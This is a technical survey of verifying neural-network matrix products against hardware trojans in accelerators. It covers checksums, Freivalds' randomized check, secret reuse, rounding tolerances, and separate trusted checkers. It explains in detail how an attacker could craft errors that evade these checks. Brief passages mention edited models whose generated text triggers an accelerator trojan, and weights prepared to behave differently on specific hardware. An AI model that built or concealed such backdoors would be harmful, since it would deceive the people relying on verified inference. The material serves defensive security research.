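If a trojan activates only when one 32-bit input has a particular value, a million random tests have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of triggering it. For a 64-bit value, the chance is about 1 in 18 trillion. But an attacker who can send inputs to the chip can supply the value at any time. The circuit that detects the value can be small. The trojan in *HAMLOCK* (2025), an attack on image classifiers, only has to compare a few bits.

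A trigger can also depend on time. Ahmed and colleagues used counters in two modes, periodic and persistent. Their trojan went unnoticed through the whole design process and then worked on a real circuit board. A 56-bit counter that advances a billion times a second takes more than two years to run through its values, far longer than any factory test.

Testing the parts separately may not reveal the trojan. In the attack that Amgain and colleagues built, the edited model behaves normally on trusted hardware, and the altered accelerator behaves normally until the trigger appears. The trigger can be text that the model generates, so someone who inspects only the prompts may never see it.

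Checking results while the chip is in use helps because the check is running when the trojan becomes active. But the same trigger can control a trojan in the checker. An engineer might test the checker by feeding it a wrong product and confirming that it raises an alarm. This test would reveal a comparator that always receives zeros, but not one that receives zeros only when the trigger is present.

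The table gives the outcome for each position while the trojan is active.

| Position of the trojan | Change in the example | What the plain checksum still catches |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before the chip takes the sums | 7 in B becomes 9, and its row sum becomes 17 | No change to the input |
| Input, after the chip takes the sums | 7 in B becomes 9, but its row sum stays 15 | A change to a single entry, if it affects the product; not a pair of changes that balance within a row of B |
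| Array, data only | 19 becomes 29 | Any error matrix with a row or column that does not add up to zero |
| Array, data and sums together | 19 becomes 29, and the three related sums each rise by 10 | Nothing, if the trojan adjusts every affected sum |
| Comparator or alarm wire | 50 becomes 58, and the alarm stays at "no error" | Nothing that reaches the rest of the system |
| After the comparison | 19 becomes 29 in memory | Nothing, unless the chip checks again when it reads the data |

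## Drawing the check at random and keeping it from the chip

Every zero-sum attack relies on the attacker knowing the check vector in advance. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check that compares the same two quantities, Cs and A(Bs), but draws the vector s at random. The attacker then has to choose an error without knowing which errors will pass.

### Freivalds' check

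The checker holds A and B and receives a claimed product C. It draws each entry of the vector s independently and uniformly from a set S of numbers. It then computes Bs, A(Bs) and Cs, and accepts C if A(Bs) equals Cs. For n-by-n matrices this takes 3n² multiplications, as Tramèr and Boneh (2018) note in *Slalom*, a design for checking neural networks that run on untrusted processors. At n = 4,096 that is about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for the product itself.

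Take the altered product from the running example, with rows (29, 12) and (33, 60), and suppose the checker draws s = (3, 5). Then Bs = (45, 61) and A(Bs) = (167, 379), but Cs = (147, 399). The mismatch depends only on the error matrix:

$$Es=\begin{pmatrix}10&-10\\-10&10\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-20\\20\end{pmatrix}$$

This error passes only if both entries of s are equal. The plain row checksum always uses s = (1, 1), so it misses the error every time.

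To see why no error can do better than chance, suppose C is wrong. Then E has a nonzero entry somewhere, say in row i and column j. Imagine that the checker draws $s_j$ last. Row i passes only if

$$E_{ij}s_j=-\sum_{k\neq j}E_{ik}s_k$$

The checker has already drawn everything on the right, and $E_{ij}$ is not zero, so only one value of $s_j$ solves the equation. The checker draws that value with probability 1/|S| if it is in S and 0 otherwise. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/|S|, whatever the error, and a correct product always passes.

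If the checker repeats the test with k independent vectors, the soundness error falls to 1/|S|ᵏ. With entries of 0 or 1, each test misses a wrong product at most half the time, so 20 vectors bring the chance of missing it below one in a million. Fewer vectors are needed if the entries come from a larger set. Tramèr and Boneh draw entries between −2¹⁹ and 2¹⁹ and use two vectors, which gives an error of about one in a trillion.

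The error in the running example is the best kind for the attacker because its rows are multiples of each other, so both go undetected if s meets a single condition. If E has r independent rows, s has to meet r separate conditions, and the probability that the error goes undetected drops to at most 1/|S|ʳ.

The improvement comes entirely from the attacker not knowing where the blind spot is. The blind spot is no smaller than before, because for any particular s, the condition Es = 0 constrains at most n dimensions of the error space, fewer than the 2n − 1 that the row and column sums constrain.

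The proof also divides by $E_{ij}$, which is not always possible in computer arithmetic. With 32-bit integers that wrap around, the attacker can add 2³¹ to a single entry. If the random multiplier for that entry is even, the error becomes a multiple of 2³² and wraps to zero, so it passes the check half the time even if S contains every 32-bit number. Tramèr and Boneh avoid this by calculating modulo a prime, 2²⁴ − 3, which is larger than any value their networks produce. The checker must then reject entries outside the allowed range, because an entry that is too high by exactly the prime would pass the check. In the design by Xue and colleagues, the protected module rejects these values instead of reducing them.

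### Drawing late or drawing in secret

The proof works only if E does not depend on s. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, give an example of a random method that fails without this independence. The method estimates the squared length of a list of numbers by giving each number a random sign, adding them up and squaring the total. If the list consists of 4,096 ones and minus ones that match the random signs, the estimate is 4,096 times too large.

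In a matrix check, the attacker wants the mismatch to be zero. An attacker who knows that s = (3, 5) can add 5 to the 19 in the first row and subtract 3 from the 22. The new row, (24, 19), still gives 24×3 + 19×5 = 167, so the mismatch is zero even though the first picture changes class.

A checker can keep E independent of s by drawing s only after the chip can no longer change C. It can then publish s so that anyone can repeat the check, but it needs a new vector for the next product because the attacker now knows s.

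The other option is to draw s in advance and keep it secret, which saves work if one of the matrices stays the same. A neural network uses the same weight matrix W for every input, so the checker can compute Ws once and store it with s. For an input row x and a claimed output row y, it compares y·s with x·(Ws). Tramèr and Boneh prove that a wrong y passes with probability at most 1/|S|. In the running example, W is B and x is (1, 2). The checker computes 19×3 + 22×5 = 167 from the output and 1×45 + 2×61 = 167 from the input. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the check takes 8,192 multiplications, while recomputing the output row takes 16.8 million.

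The checker has to hide Ws as carefully as s. If W is square and invertible, anyone who knows W and reads Ws can solve for s. Here, solving with Ws = (45, 61) gives s = (3, 5).

With a secret draw, a trojan that reads the stored s can defeat every later check. A late draw avoids this weakness because the trojan gains nothing by reading s afterward. But a late draw requires too much computation when a language model generates text one token at a time. Each step multiplies only a single row by W, and computing Ws for a new s takes as much work as the layer itself.

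Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, found a way to use late draws at low cost. One could check t randomly chosen entries of y, but if only one of m entries is wrong, the sample misses it with probability 1 − t/m. They therefore apply an error-correcting code, which turns any nonzero error into a longer list with at least a fraction δ of nonzero entries. Anyone can compute the encoded weights once and publish them. For each result, the checker draws a new vector with only t nonzero entries, so it has to combine only t rows of the encoded weights. A wrong result passes with probability at most

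$$(1-\delta)^t+\frac{1}{|F|-1}$$

where |F| is the number of elements in the field. With a 31-bit field and a code for which δ = 0.2, their formulas require 128 nonzero entries and two repetitions to reach 2⁻⁴⁰. The checker stores no secret, but it needs room for encoded weights that are larger than W, and it has to protect them from alteration.

### Freezing the result before drawing

A late draw is safe only if the chip really cannot change C afterwards. The protected module in the design by Xue and colleagues therefore freezes the data first, an order they call "freeze before challenge". For matrix products it has four steps:

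1. The protected module confirms that A and B are the exact data on its records.
2. It copies the claimed C into its own memory, or seals it cryptographically in outside memory so that it can detect any change.
3. It draws secret random vectors and compares Cs with A(Bs) for each.
4. If every comparison passes, it uses the copy of C that it froze.

Xue and colleagues calculate modulo 2⁶¹ − 1 and draw their random values from the whole field. With one random vector per product, an attacker who makes four billion attempts has at most about a 1 in 500 million chance of succeeding even once. Using two vectors lowers that bound to about 2⁻⁹⁰. The matrix check is optional, and they switched it off in every configuration they evaluated, so the overhead it adds to their design is unknown.

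The main check covers values that two protected modules reconstruct together. Each module freezes its data and sends the other a hash of it. The modules then derive the random weights from both hashes and a secret key, so altering the data before the freeze would also change the weights unpredictably.

### Reusing a secret vector

The checker may reuse a stored vector for thousands of multiplications, and every rejection gives the attacker information about it. Suppose the checker works modulo 251 with n = 2. If it rejects the error in the running example, the attacker learns that the entries of s differ. The attacker can then test whether one entry is twice the other, and so on. There are 251 possible ratios, plus the case in which the first entry is zero, so the attacker finds a passing error in at most 252 attempts.

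Seeing rejections gives the attacker little advantage over guessing blindly. Correct results always pass, so their acceptance reveals nothing. Every wrong result is rejected until the first one passes, so the attacker could have written the list of attempts beforehand. Each error on that list passes with probability at most 1/|S|ᵏ, so the chance that at least one of q attempts succeeds is at most q/|S|ᵏ.

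Tramèr and Boneh apply this rule so that they can reuse their vectors. With about 40 bits of security per layer, the chance of fooling the check anywhere in a 50-layer network is below 1 in 22 billion. The secret does leak over repeated queries, as Merbaum and colleagues object, but slowly. After a million wrong results, the chance that any has passed is about one in a million.

After the first success, the attacker knows an error that will pass again as long as s stays the same. Any multiple of a passing error row also passes, in any row of the product. If the checker uses the same s for several layers, as Tramèr and Boneh suggest to save memory, the error works in every layer of that width. If a manufacturer installs the same s in many chips, the error works in all of them.

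A successful attack raises no alarm, so the checker cannot wait for one before replacing s. Replacing s on a schedule limits how long an attacker can use a known error, and each replacement requires computing a new Ws for each layer.

The bound also assumes that someone acts on rejections. If the software logs the alarm but uses the result anyway, the attacker doesn't need an error that passes the check. Silent retries are less obviously harmful, because recomputing is a sensible response to an accidental fault, but they give an attacker more attempts. If a trojan corrupts 1,000 results a second and the system retries each time, the bound guarantees nothing after about 17 minutes with one vector from Tramèr and Boneh's range. With two vectors, the guarantee lasts 35 years on one chip, but only 31 hours if 10,000 chips share the same secret.

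In the strictest approach, taken by Xue and colleagues, a failed check invalidates the whole session, and the module permits no retry with the same random material. This keeps q small, but an attacker can halt the system at will, and an accidental fault halts it too. A less drastic policy is to recompute the result on other hardware, draw a new s, and take a chip out of service after repeated failures.

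### What the alarm gives away

The bound for reuse assumes that the attacker learns only whether the whole product passed. ABFT designs often report which rows failed so that the system can locate a fault. This report lets the attacker test a different guess about the secret vector in each row. In the example modulo 251, the attacker can find a passing error from a single report if the product has at least 252 rows.

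Revealing the size of the mismatches is worse. If the trojan adds 1 to every entry on the diagonal of C, the error matrix E is the identity matrix, so the mismatches Es equal s. In the running example, the chip returns the rows (20, 22) and (43, 51), and the mismatches are 3 and 5. A system that writes mismatches to a readable log, or visibly uses them to correct results, can therefore reveal s after one wrong product. The module in Xue and colleagues' design gives the same general failure message in every case, and it finishes checking the whole batch first so that the timing doesn't show where the failure was.

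Revealing even one bit per attempt can be too much if the bit depends on the size of the error. *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2012) studies a secret matrix with r rows that compresses a long list of numbers to r measurements. An algorithm uses those measurements to decide whether the list's Euclidean length is at most 1 or at least B. The attacker chooses the lists and sees only the answers.

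The attack begins with random lists. Those that get the answer "long" lean slightly towards the directions that the secret rows measure. The attacker collects many of these lists and computes the direction they have most in common, which lies almost entirely within the space spanned by the secret rows. The attacker then avoids that direction and repeats the process. After at most r rounds, the attacker can produce lists on which the answers are often wrong. The number of queries grows only polynomially with r and B, and the attack works against every secret matrix except those with nearly as many rows as the list has entries.

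*No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen and Stemmer, 2026) reduces the number of queries an attack needs to roughly k² for k secret rows, if the answers must be accurate to within a constant factor. The attack works even against a responder who knows it and changes the rule for answering after every query. Known defenses, which randomize the answers, withstand about k² queries, and the attack shows that no defense with a fixed secret matrix can withstand substantially more.

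In a matrix check, the list is a row of errors, the secret rows are the k check vectors, and the answer is the alarm. An exact check rejects a tiny error as readily as a huge one, so nearly every random list gets the same answer and these attacks have no trend to follow. The attacker can only guess, which takes on the order of |S|ᵏ attempts instead of k². But a check that allows small mismatches for rounding distinguishes small errors from large ones, so a secret vector that is safe to reuse with whole numbers may not be safe with floating-point numbers. The theorems count false alarms as well as missed errors, so they don't guarantee that the attacker will find a wrong result that passes, though learning which directions the secret vectors measure is most of what the attacker needs to find one.

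Working modulo a prime does not by itself prevent such attacks. In *A Strong Separation for Adversarially Robust $\ell_0$ Estimation for Linear Sketches*, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2024) break secret matrices over such fields with about r³ queries. The attack in *One Attack to Rule Them All* (2024) needs about k² queries against estimators that look only at which measurements are zero. Both attacks target methods that estimate how many entries of a list are nonzero, so the answers must distinguish lists with few nonzero entries from lists with many. An exact check does not make this distinction because it raises the same alarm for any number of wrong entries.

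### Where the random numbers come from

If a trojan can read or predict s, the check is no better than a published checksum. Keeping the seed in the suspect chip's memory therefore does not protect the check, because the algorithm that turns the seed into s is usually public and a trojan that reads the seed can compute s. Woodruff and Zhou call an attacker with this kind of access a white-box adversary.

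The seed also has to be long enough. Tramèr and Boneh's security theorem assumes a cryptographically secure generator. A generator with a 32-bit seed can produce only about 4.3 billion different vectors. An attacker who doesn't know the seed can still choose a row of 4,096 errors that cancels against any 4,095 of those vectors at once, because each vector imposes one linear condition. The attacker's chance of passing a check with one vector is therefore at least 1 in about a million, even if each entry comes from a field of 2⁶¹ − 1 numbers.

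Publishing s after each check makes a short seed more dangerous. The attacker can try all 4.3 billion seeds, find the one that produced the published vector, and predict every later vector.

A manufacturer can also sabotage the generator. In 2013, Becker and colleagues described a trojan that adds no transistors or wires. They changed the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves, in a random number generator based on Intel's design. Some internal bits then stayed constant, so an attacker who knew them had to guess only 32 bits instead of 128. The altered design still passed the self-test that Intel recommended and a standard set of statistical tests. Such tests detect visible patterns, and the output had none for anyone who didn't know the constants.

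One precaution is to add, modulo the prime, the outputs of two generators from different manufacturers. The sum is uniform if at least one output is uniform and independent of the other. Each generator has to commit to its number before it receives the other's, or a sabotaged one could set its number to control the sum. Keeping the random source away from the hardware under test also helps. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for measuring how heavily someone is using a graphics processor. The challenger draws random numbers from its own hardware generator and checks the processor's matrix products with five rounds of Freivalds' test.

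### Using fewer random bits

A uniform vector of 4,096 entries modulo 2⁶¹ − 1 takes about 250,000 random bits. The checker can save nearly all of them by drawing a single number r and using its powers, s = (1, r, r², …, rⁿ⁻¹). Each row of E then becomes a polynomial in r of degree at most n − 1, which has at most n − 1 roots unless the row is zero, so a wrong product passes with probability at most (n − 1)/|S|.

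An attacker can reach this bound by picking n − 1 values of r and using the coefficients of a polynomial with those roots as a row of errors. With n = 4,096 and arithmetic modulo 2⁶¹ − 1, the attacker's chance is still only about 2⁻⁴⁹. With Tramèr and Boneh's prime it is about 1 in 4,100, so the checker would need more repetitions or a larger field. Reusing r is also riskier, because one success narrows it to 4,095 candidates, and about 12 more answers, each halving the list, reveal r and with it the whole vector. Merbaum and colleagues mention earlier work that uses error-correcting codes to save random bits, but its check still takes time proportional to n².

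For whole numbers of limited size, the check needs no randomness if r is larger than any possible error. If every entry is between 0 and 99, r = 100 gives the public vector s = (1, 100), which turns the row (19, 22) into 19 + 2,200 = 2,219. Errors cannot cancel because this number contains both entries side by side. The check therefore needs neither secrecy nor a late draw, but the numbers become enormous. For 4,096 entries of 32 bits each, the last weight has about 131,000 bits, and computing A(Bs) with ordinary multiplication takes about as much work as computing the whole product.

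## Setting a tolerance for rounding error

Most neural networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. A check on such numbers has to accept any mismatch below a tolerance, so an attacker can hide errors by keeping the mismatch they cause below it.

### Why the two sums disagree

Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in neural networks, keeps eight significant bits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 258.

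A matrix check adds numbers in two different orders by design. One side computes and rounds every entry of C and then adds up each row, while the other adds up the rows of B before multiplying. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that results also vary with the kernel (the program that carries out the multiplication on the chip) and with how many inputs the chip processes together. A second machine may therefore return different bits for the same product. Repeating the work on one machine can give identical bits, as it did in all 44 computations that Khosla repeated on a graphics processor, but the mismatch between the two sides of the check remains because they are different calculations.

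### From worst-case bounds to measured thresholds

The most cautious tolerance assumes that every rounding error is as large as possible and in the same direction. If one rounding changes a number by at most a fraction u, then rounding changes a sum of K products by at most about Ku, relative to the size of the matrices. This formula is valid only if Ku is at most 0.01. For K = 4,096, Khosla gives Ku as 0.0005 for 32-bit numbers, 4 for the standard 16-bit format and 32 for bfloat16, so the formula provides no usable threshold in either 16-bit format.

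Even where the formula holds, the tolerance it gives is too large, because roundings go up as well as down and mostly cancel. Turmon, Granat and colleagues, in *Tests and Tolerances for High-Performance Software-Implemented Fault Detection*, wanted to use ordinary processors in space, where radiation flips bits. They used the worst-case theory only to learn how rounding error grows with the inputs. They divided each mismatch by the size of the matrices, then looked for the lowest threshold that gave no false alarms in simulation. About 30 percent of the bits they flipped changed a number by less than one part in ten billion. They excluded these flips from one set of results as too small to matter, which is reasonable for scientific data in 64-bit numbers.

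Braun, Halder and Wunderlich (2014), in *A-ABFT*, treated each rounding error as random, added up the variances and set the tolerance at three standard deviations. For 64-bit numbers between −1 and 1, this tolerance was 51 to 159 times tighter than a simplified worst-case bound. It caught 86 to 96 percent of single-bit flips in the mantissa, compared with 63 to 85 percent for the worst-case bound. Both tolerances caught every flip of a sign or exponent bit.

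Gao and colleagues tightened the tolerance further by modelling the difference between the two sums instead of bounding the error of each. They estimate the variance of each row from its mean, maximum and minimum, which takes a single pass over the data. In their tests, which ran up to 100,000 trials per setting, neither their method nor the one by Braun and colleagues raised a false alarm. The table shows how far each tolerance exceeded the actual mismatch for 2,048-by-2,048 matrices.

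| Number format | Braun and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 161 times | 7 times |
| 32-bit | 322 times | 7 times |
| Bfloat16 | 4,233 times | 158 times |

The tolerances in the bfloat16 row would let an attacker make large changes undetected. The matrices in that test had random entries between 0 and 1, so a typical entry of the product is about 512, while the tighter of the two tolerances was 8,860. A trojan could set such an entry to zero or multiply it by ten, and the row sum would still pass. Accidental errors can also go undetected. Gao and colleagues tried two kinds of random data with 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, and with one of them they caught none of the bit flips that changed a number by a factor of 16.

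Much of this slack comes from rounding the product to 16 bits before checking it. Matrix units usually add in 32-bit precision and round only at the end. If the chip checks the sums before rounding them, the tolerance can be about 1,000 times smaller, according to Gao and colleagues. But the next layer reads the rounded copy, which a trojan can still change after the check.

Khosla set a threshold for bfloat16 from measurements alone, using about 80 million row mismatches from 20,000 clean multiplications. Khosla fitted a curve to the largest mismatches and extrapolated to the level that a clean multiplication should exceed only once in a million times. With this threshold, the check caught 76 percent of single flips in the exponent, short of the 90 percent goal Khosla had set beforehand, and none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest mantissa bits. Real faults may be even harder to catch.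 Khosla cites a 2025 study in which Jeffrey Ma and colleagues tried checksums on 15 machines known to corrupt data. In 32-bit arithmetic, the check missed the corruption on 14 of them, and in bfloat16 it raised false alarms on healthy machines.

An attacker could also exploit a mistake that Khosla found in the analysis code. Some flips made the mismatch infinite or undefined. A comparison with an undefined number is always false, so code that raises an alarm only if the mismatch exceeds the threshold misses an undefined mismatch. The check should instead accept a result only if the mismatch is a finite number below the threshold.

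Measured thresholds have another weakness against trojans. Khosla warns against reusing a threshold on other hardware, because rounding differs between chips and software versions. But if the defender calibrates on the suspect chip, a trojan active during calibration can add a little noise to every result and so widen the tolerance for later checks. Comparing several chips would expose a single noisy one, but not a trojan that the manufacturer put in all of them.

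### What the tolerance gives each attacker

An attacker who knows the check vector hardly needs the tolerance, because they can choose errors of any size that cancel in the checksum. The tolerance only lets them also make a small change to a single entry without balancing it elsewhere.

A secret vector limits the attacker to small errors, if its entries come from a suitable distribution. Random signs would not do. If each entry of s is 1 or −1, the errors (10, −10) cancel exactly whenever the two signs agree, which is half the time. The Gaussian variant of Freivalds' check, proposed by Ji and colleagues, draws each entry from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let e be one row of the error matrix and |e| its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The mismatch e·s then also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation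 |e|. It stays within a tolerance ε with probability

$$2\Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{|e|}\right)-1\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{\varepsilon}{|e|}\;\approx\;0.8\,\frac{\varepsilon}{|e|}$$

where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve to the left of x. Only the length of e matters, so the attacker gains nothing by arranging the errors in a pattern. The row (10, −10) has length 14.1, and with a tolerance of 0.1 it passes less than 0.6 percent of the time.

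Independent vectors multiply these probabilities:

| Length of the error row | Passes one vector | Passes ten vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Half the tolerance | 95% | 63% |
| Equal to the tolerance | 68% | 2.2% |
| 2 times the tolerance | 38% | 0.007% |
| 10 times the tolerance | 8% | about 1 in 100 billion |
| 100 times the tolerance | 0.8% | about 1 in 10²¹ |

Using more check vectors sharpens the boundary between errors that pass and errors that are caught, but does not move it much below the tolerance. An attacker who keeps the length of every row of the error matrix E well below the tolerance can alter the whole matrix and pass almost every time.

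The attacker can also put a row's whole allowance into one entry. Suppose each of the 4,096 entries in a correct row has a random rounding error of typical size δ. Rounding alone then produces a checksum mismatch of typical size 64δ, since √4,096 = 64. A tolerance of eight times that, to cover every row with some margin, is 512δ. The attacker can therefore change one entry by several hundred times its normal rounding error and still pass the check.

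*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the Gaussian check to attention, the part of a language model that lets each token (a word or piece of a word) draw on earlier ones. An untrusted graphics processor does the heavy computation, and a protected part of the main processor keeps s secret and checks the results. Attention also needs exponentials, which a linear check can't cover. The protected part therefore raises each claimed exponential to a secret whole-number power, multiplies the results and takes the logarithm. If the claimed exponentials of $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are correct and the secret powers are $a_1, a_2, \dots$, this gives $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + \dots$. The protected part computes that sum separately and compares the two values, again with a tolerance.

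Chen and colleagues set each tolerance at twice the largest mismatch in clean runs and repeated each check ten times. In 1,000 trials per check, they changed random entries by 1 percent, or by 0.01 if the entry was smaller than 1. The checks caught every corrupted result and rejected none of 1,000 clean ones. They also ran 11 to 20 times faster than recomputing the same step in the protected part. These results show that the checks work on errors of that size, but an attacker would choose smaller ones. Chen and colleagues did not measure the largest error that still gets through.

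The protected part also draws s in advance and keeps using it as a reply gets longer. When the check has a tolerance, this exposes s to attacks like Hardt and Woodruff's, so a design like this should replace s after any rejection.

### Whether errors that small matter

Chen and colleagues compared their system's output with ordinary inference on four language models. The scores each model uses to pick its next token differed by at most 0.0031, and the highest-scoring token was always the same. But nobody tampered with these runs, so the comparison covers ordinary rounding error and not an attacker who uses the full tolerance.

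Small errors matter most when a decision is close. If a classifier's two best scores are 22.00 and 21.99, lowering the first and raising the second by 0.006 reverses their order. A language model also uses scores to choose each token, and Solberg notes that changing one token changes every later one. In a reply of several thousand tokens, the attacker needs only one close choice at a useful place.

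Errors can also build up across layers. Even if no layer amplifies them, random errors of equal size add up over 50 layers to about seven times the error of one layer (√50 ≈ 7), while errors in the same direction add up to fifty times. The checks don't detect this growth because each one compares a layer's output with the inputs the layer received, including any errors from earlier layers.

Some designers set the tolerance by how much error a model can withstand. Khosla describes a 2025 scheme by Tong Xie and colleagues with thresholds that allow accuracy to fall by 0.5 percent. This avoids needless recomputation for accidental errors, but an attacker could concentrate the whole 0.5 percent loss on the few inputs that matter to them. The model may also be part of the attack. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports that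 someone can prepare a model's weights so that tiny numerical differences between machines change its behavior.

### Using exact arithmetic instead

A check on whole numbers needs no tolerance. Tramèr and Boneh convert a trained network by multiplying every input and weight by 256 and rounding, so 0.3 becomes 77. Multiplying two such numbers gives a result scaled by 256², so after each layer the system divides by 256 and rounds again to restore the original scale. They represent these whole numbers modulo the prime 2²⁴ − 3. 32-bit floating-point numbers can hold whole numbers of this size exactly, so the graphics processor can use its fast floating-point circuits without rounding error. The conversion reduced accuracy on a standard image test from 71.0 to 70.6 percent for one network and from 76.9 to 76.4 percent for another.

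The conversion works only if every value stays below 2²⁴. A layer's outputs are scaled by 65,536, so their unscaled values must stay below 256. Tramèr and Boneh leave out training because the weights change too much in size for one fixed scale and the checker would have to keep recomputing its stored products. Chen and colleagues rejected this approach for attention because attention's exponentials are not whole numbers.

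Solberg avoids both limits for running a trained language model by converting the model to integer arithmetic. The integer version gives each row of inputs its own power-of-two scale and replaces exponentials and similar functions with tables, so every step up to the choice of the next token has exactly one correct result. Solberg built it for cryptographic proofs, but it would also allow simpler checks. A trusted machine could rerun any step, including those between multiplications, and compare the results bit for bit. The conversion loses some accuracy. The integer model chose the same most likely token as the bfloat16 original at 86.3 percent of positions in a test text, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3 percent higher. On two newer models, scores fell by at most 1.6 points on a test of general knowledge and 1.7 points on school mathematics problems.

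Many chips already multiply 8-bit integers and add the products in 32 bits. The checksum identity holds exactly on these chips, as Khosla notes. With 4,096 products per entry, no entry exceeds about 67 million in absolute value, so a checker can work modulo the prime 2³¹ − 1, reject entries outside the possible range and draw s from the whole field. A check with one secret vector then misses a wrong product at most about once in 2 billion times, with no further loss of accuracy.

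## Moving the check to separate hardware

The check works only if the trojan can neither read the secret check vector nor suppress the alarm. Whether it can do either depends on where the checker is and who made it. Designers have put the checker in a protected region of an ordinary processor, on a chip from an older factory, in a small module beside the GPU's cache, or on the user's own laptop.

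### What independence requires

*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) studies a trusted chip that checks an untrusted one. The untrusted chip must be able to influence the trusted one only through a defined communication interface. This may require separate power supplies and shielding, because one chip can disrupt another or pick up its signals through shared wiring or electromagnetic radiation. A separate chip from the same foundry is still a weak choice, since the foundry could put a trojan in both.

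The checker also has to get A and B by a path that the suspect chip does not control. Otherwise the chip could change an entry of B from 7 to 9, for example, and the checker might accept the result because it is the correct product of A and the altered B.

The secrets have to originate in the checker and stay there. Wahby and colleagues also require isolating the suspect chip from everything except its own checker. In their design, many checkers reuse the same precomputed challenges, so a chip that could send out old challenges would help trojans in other chips prepare for them.

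Finally, results should leave the system only through the checker, so it can block a wrong answer instead of just reporting it. Wahby and colleagues suggest a fail-safe, such as a kill switch, for a chip that returns wrong answers or stops responding.

A second block on the same die meets none of these conditions by default. Whoever altered the multipliers could also have altered the block. The block and the multipliers read memory through the same controller, the block stores its secrets on the attacker's silicon, and results leave through pins that the rest of the chip drives.

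Buying the same fast chip from two foundries and comparing the outputs avoids some of these problems, but Wahby and colleagues point out that it gives no assurance if the foundries collude. They counted only five countries with top-end foundries in 2016. A checker that can be slow could come from many more suppliers.

### An enclave that checks a GPU

In Slalom, the 2018 design by Tramèr and Boneh, the checker is an SGX enclave, a region of an Intel processor that the hardware isolates from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. A remote user can request a signed statement of which code the enclave is running.

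The GPU does the multiplications. The enclave checks each product, applies the function that follows it and sends the GPU the input for the next layer. A trojan in the GPU therefore cannot change the data between two multiplications, as it could if the GPU kept the data. This is practical because the functions between multiplications take little computation, about 1.5 percent of the total in the image-recognition network VGG16.

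With 40 bits of soundness per layer, Slalom processed images 6 to 20 times as fast as the enclave could alone. The enclave alone was very slow because it ran on a single processor thread and had at most 128 MB of protected memory, while VGG16 needs about 550 MB. Storing the precomputed products Ws instead of the weights reduced the memory needed to 36 MB, so part of the twentyfold speedup came from no longer moving weights in and out of protected memory. On MobileNet, a network for phones that does little work per layer, the speedup was only 3.6 to 6.4 times.

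Tramèr and Boneh report that an unprotected GPU is at least 50 times as fast as the enclave. By that figure, adding Slalom to an existing GPU setup reduces throughput by at least 60 percent in the best case and 88 percent at the lower end of the range.

### A trusted chip from an older factory

Wahby and colleagues wanted a checker that a government or company could manufacture in a plant it trusts, even if that plant is decades out of date. Their example was India, whose 800-nanometer technology was 25 years behind the state of the art and about 100 million times worse when measured by chip area multiplied by energy use.

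This gap makes their scheme practical. In their circuit designs, one multiplication modulo 2⁶¹ − 1 takes 220 nanojoules on a 350-nanometer process and 0.21 nanojoules on a 45-nanometer one. An untrusted modern chip can therefore do much extra work and still use less energy than a trusted old chip would need for the original computation.

Their system, Zebra, uses that advantage to run a general method of proof. The untrusted chip computes the result, and the checker then sends it random challenges about each layer of additions and multiplications. The checker verifies that the responses are consistent with each other and with the inputs and outputs. Zebra is worthwhile only if the technology gap exceeds about a decade and the computation has at least tens of thousands of operations. The main comparison uses a 350-nanometer checker and a 7-nanometer untrusted chip. On large number-theoretic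 transforms, which are Fourier transforms on whole numbers modulo a prime, Zebra beat the trusted chip working alone by a factor of two to three. These figures come from circuit synthesis, simulation and a cost model, since nobody manufactured the chips.

The checker also needs precomputed data for every run, which arrives on an encrypted hard drive. At 10,000 runs a second, a 10-terabyte drive lasts about a day. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby et al., 2017) noted that the original calculations had ignored the work of producing this data.

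Matrix multiplication can be checked with much less machinery. With Freivalds' check, the suspect chip does only the multiplication, and for 4,096-by-4,096 matrices the checker does less than a thousandth as many scalar multiplications. An old, slow chip could keep up with that arithmetic, but it would also have to receive every entry of the matrices, so the connection between the chips may limit its speed before the arithmetic does.

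### A module beside the GPU's cache

In October 2026, Xue and colleagues described VIGOR-DFA, a protected module that sits on the GPU die next to the level-2 cache and can exchange data with the GPU at about 290 gigabytes a second. It extends an earlier accelerator for private inference, in which two servers compute on random-looking shares of the data. The extension adds 0.145 mm² of chip area at 7 nanometers and half a watt of power. The complete module takes up 0.046 percent of the area of an Nvidia A100 chip.

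The reported latency is 2.5 to 3.5 times that of the earlier accelerator, which assumed that both servers follow the protocol. For BERT-Base, a small language model, processing 128 tokens takes 3.83 seconds instead of 1.42. An ordinary GPU without this protection takes milliseconds. The GPU accounts for most of the added time because it must also multiply three keyed tags for each value. Xue and colleagues rely on these tags, not on the optional Freivalds check, to catch wrong products.

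Most of these figures are estimates. The area comes from circuit synthesis at 28 nanometers, where the additions take 4.6 mm², and was converted to 7 nanometers with a scaling tool. The latencies come from a performance model that Xue and colleagues calibrated on published timings of the earlier accelerator, fitting five parameters per network to two timings. They say that such a fit cannot validate the model. Their software reference version passed all 22 of its tests, but it does not include the Freivalds check.

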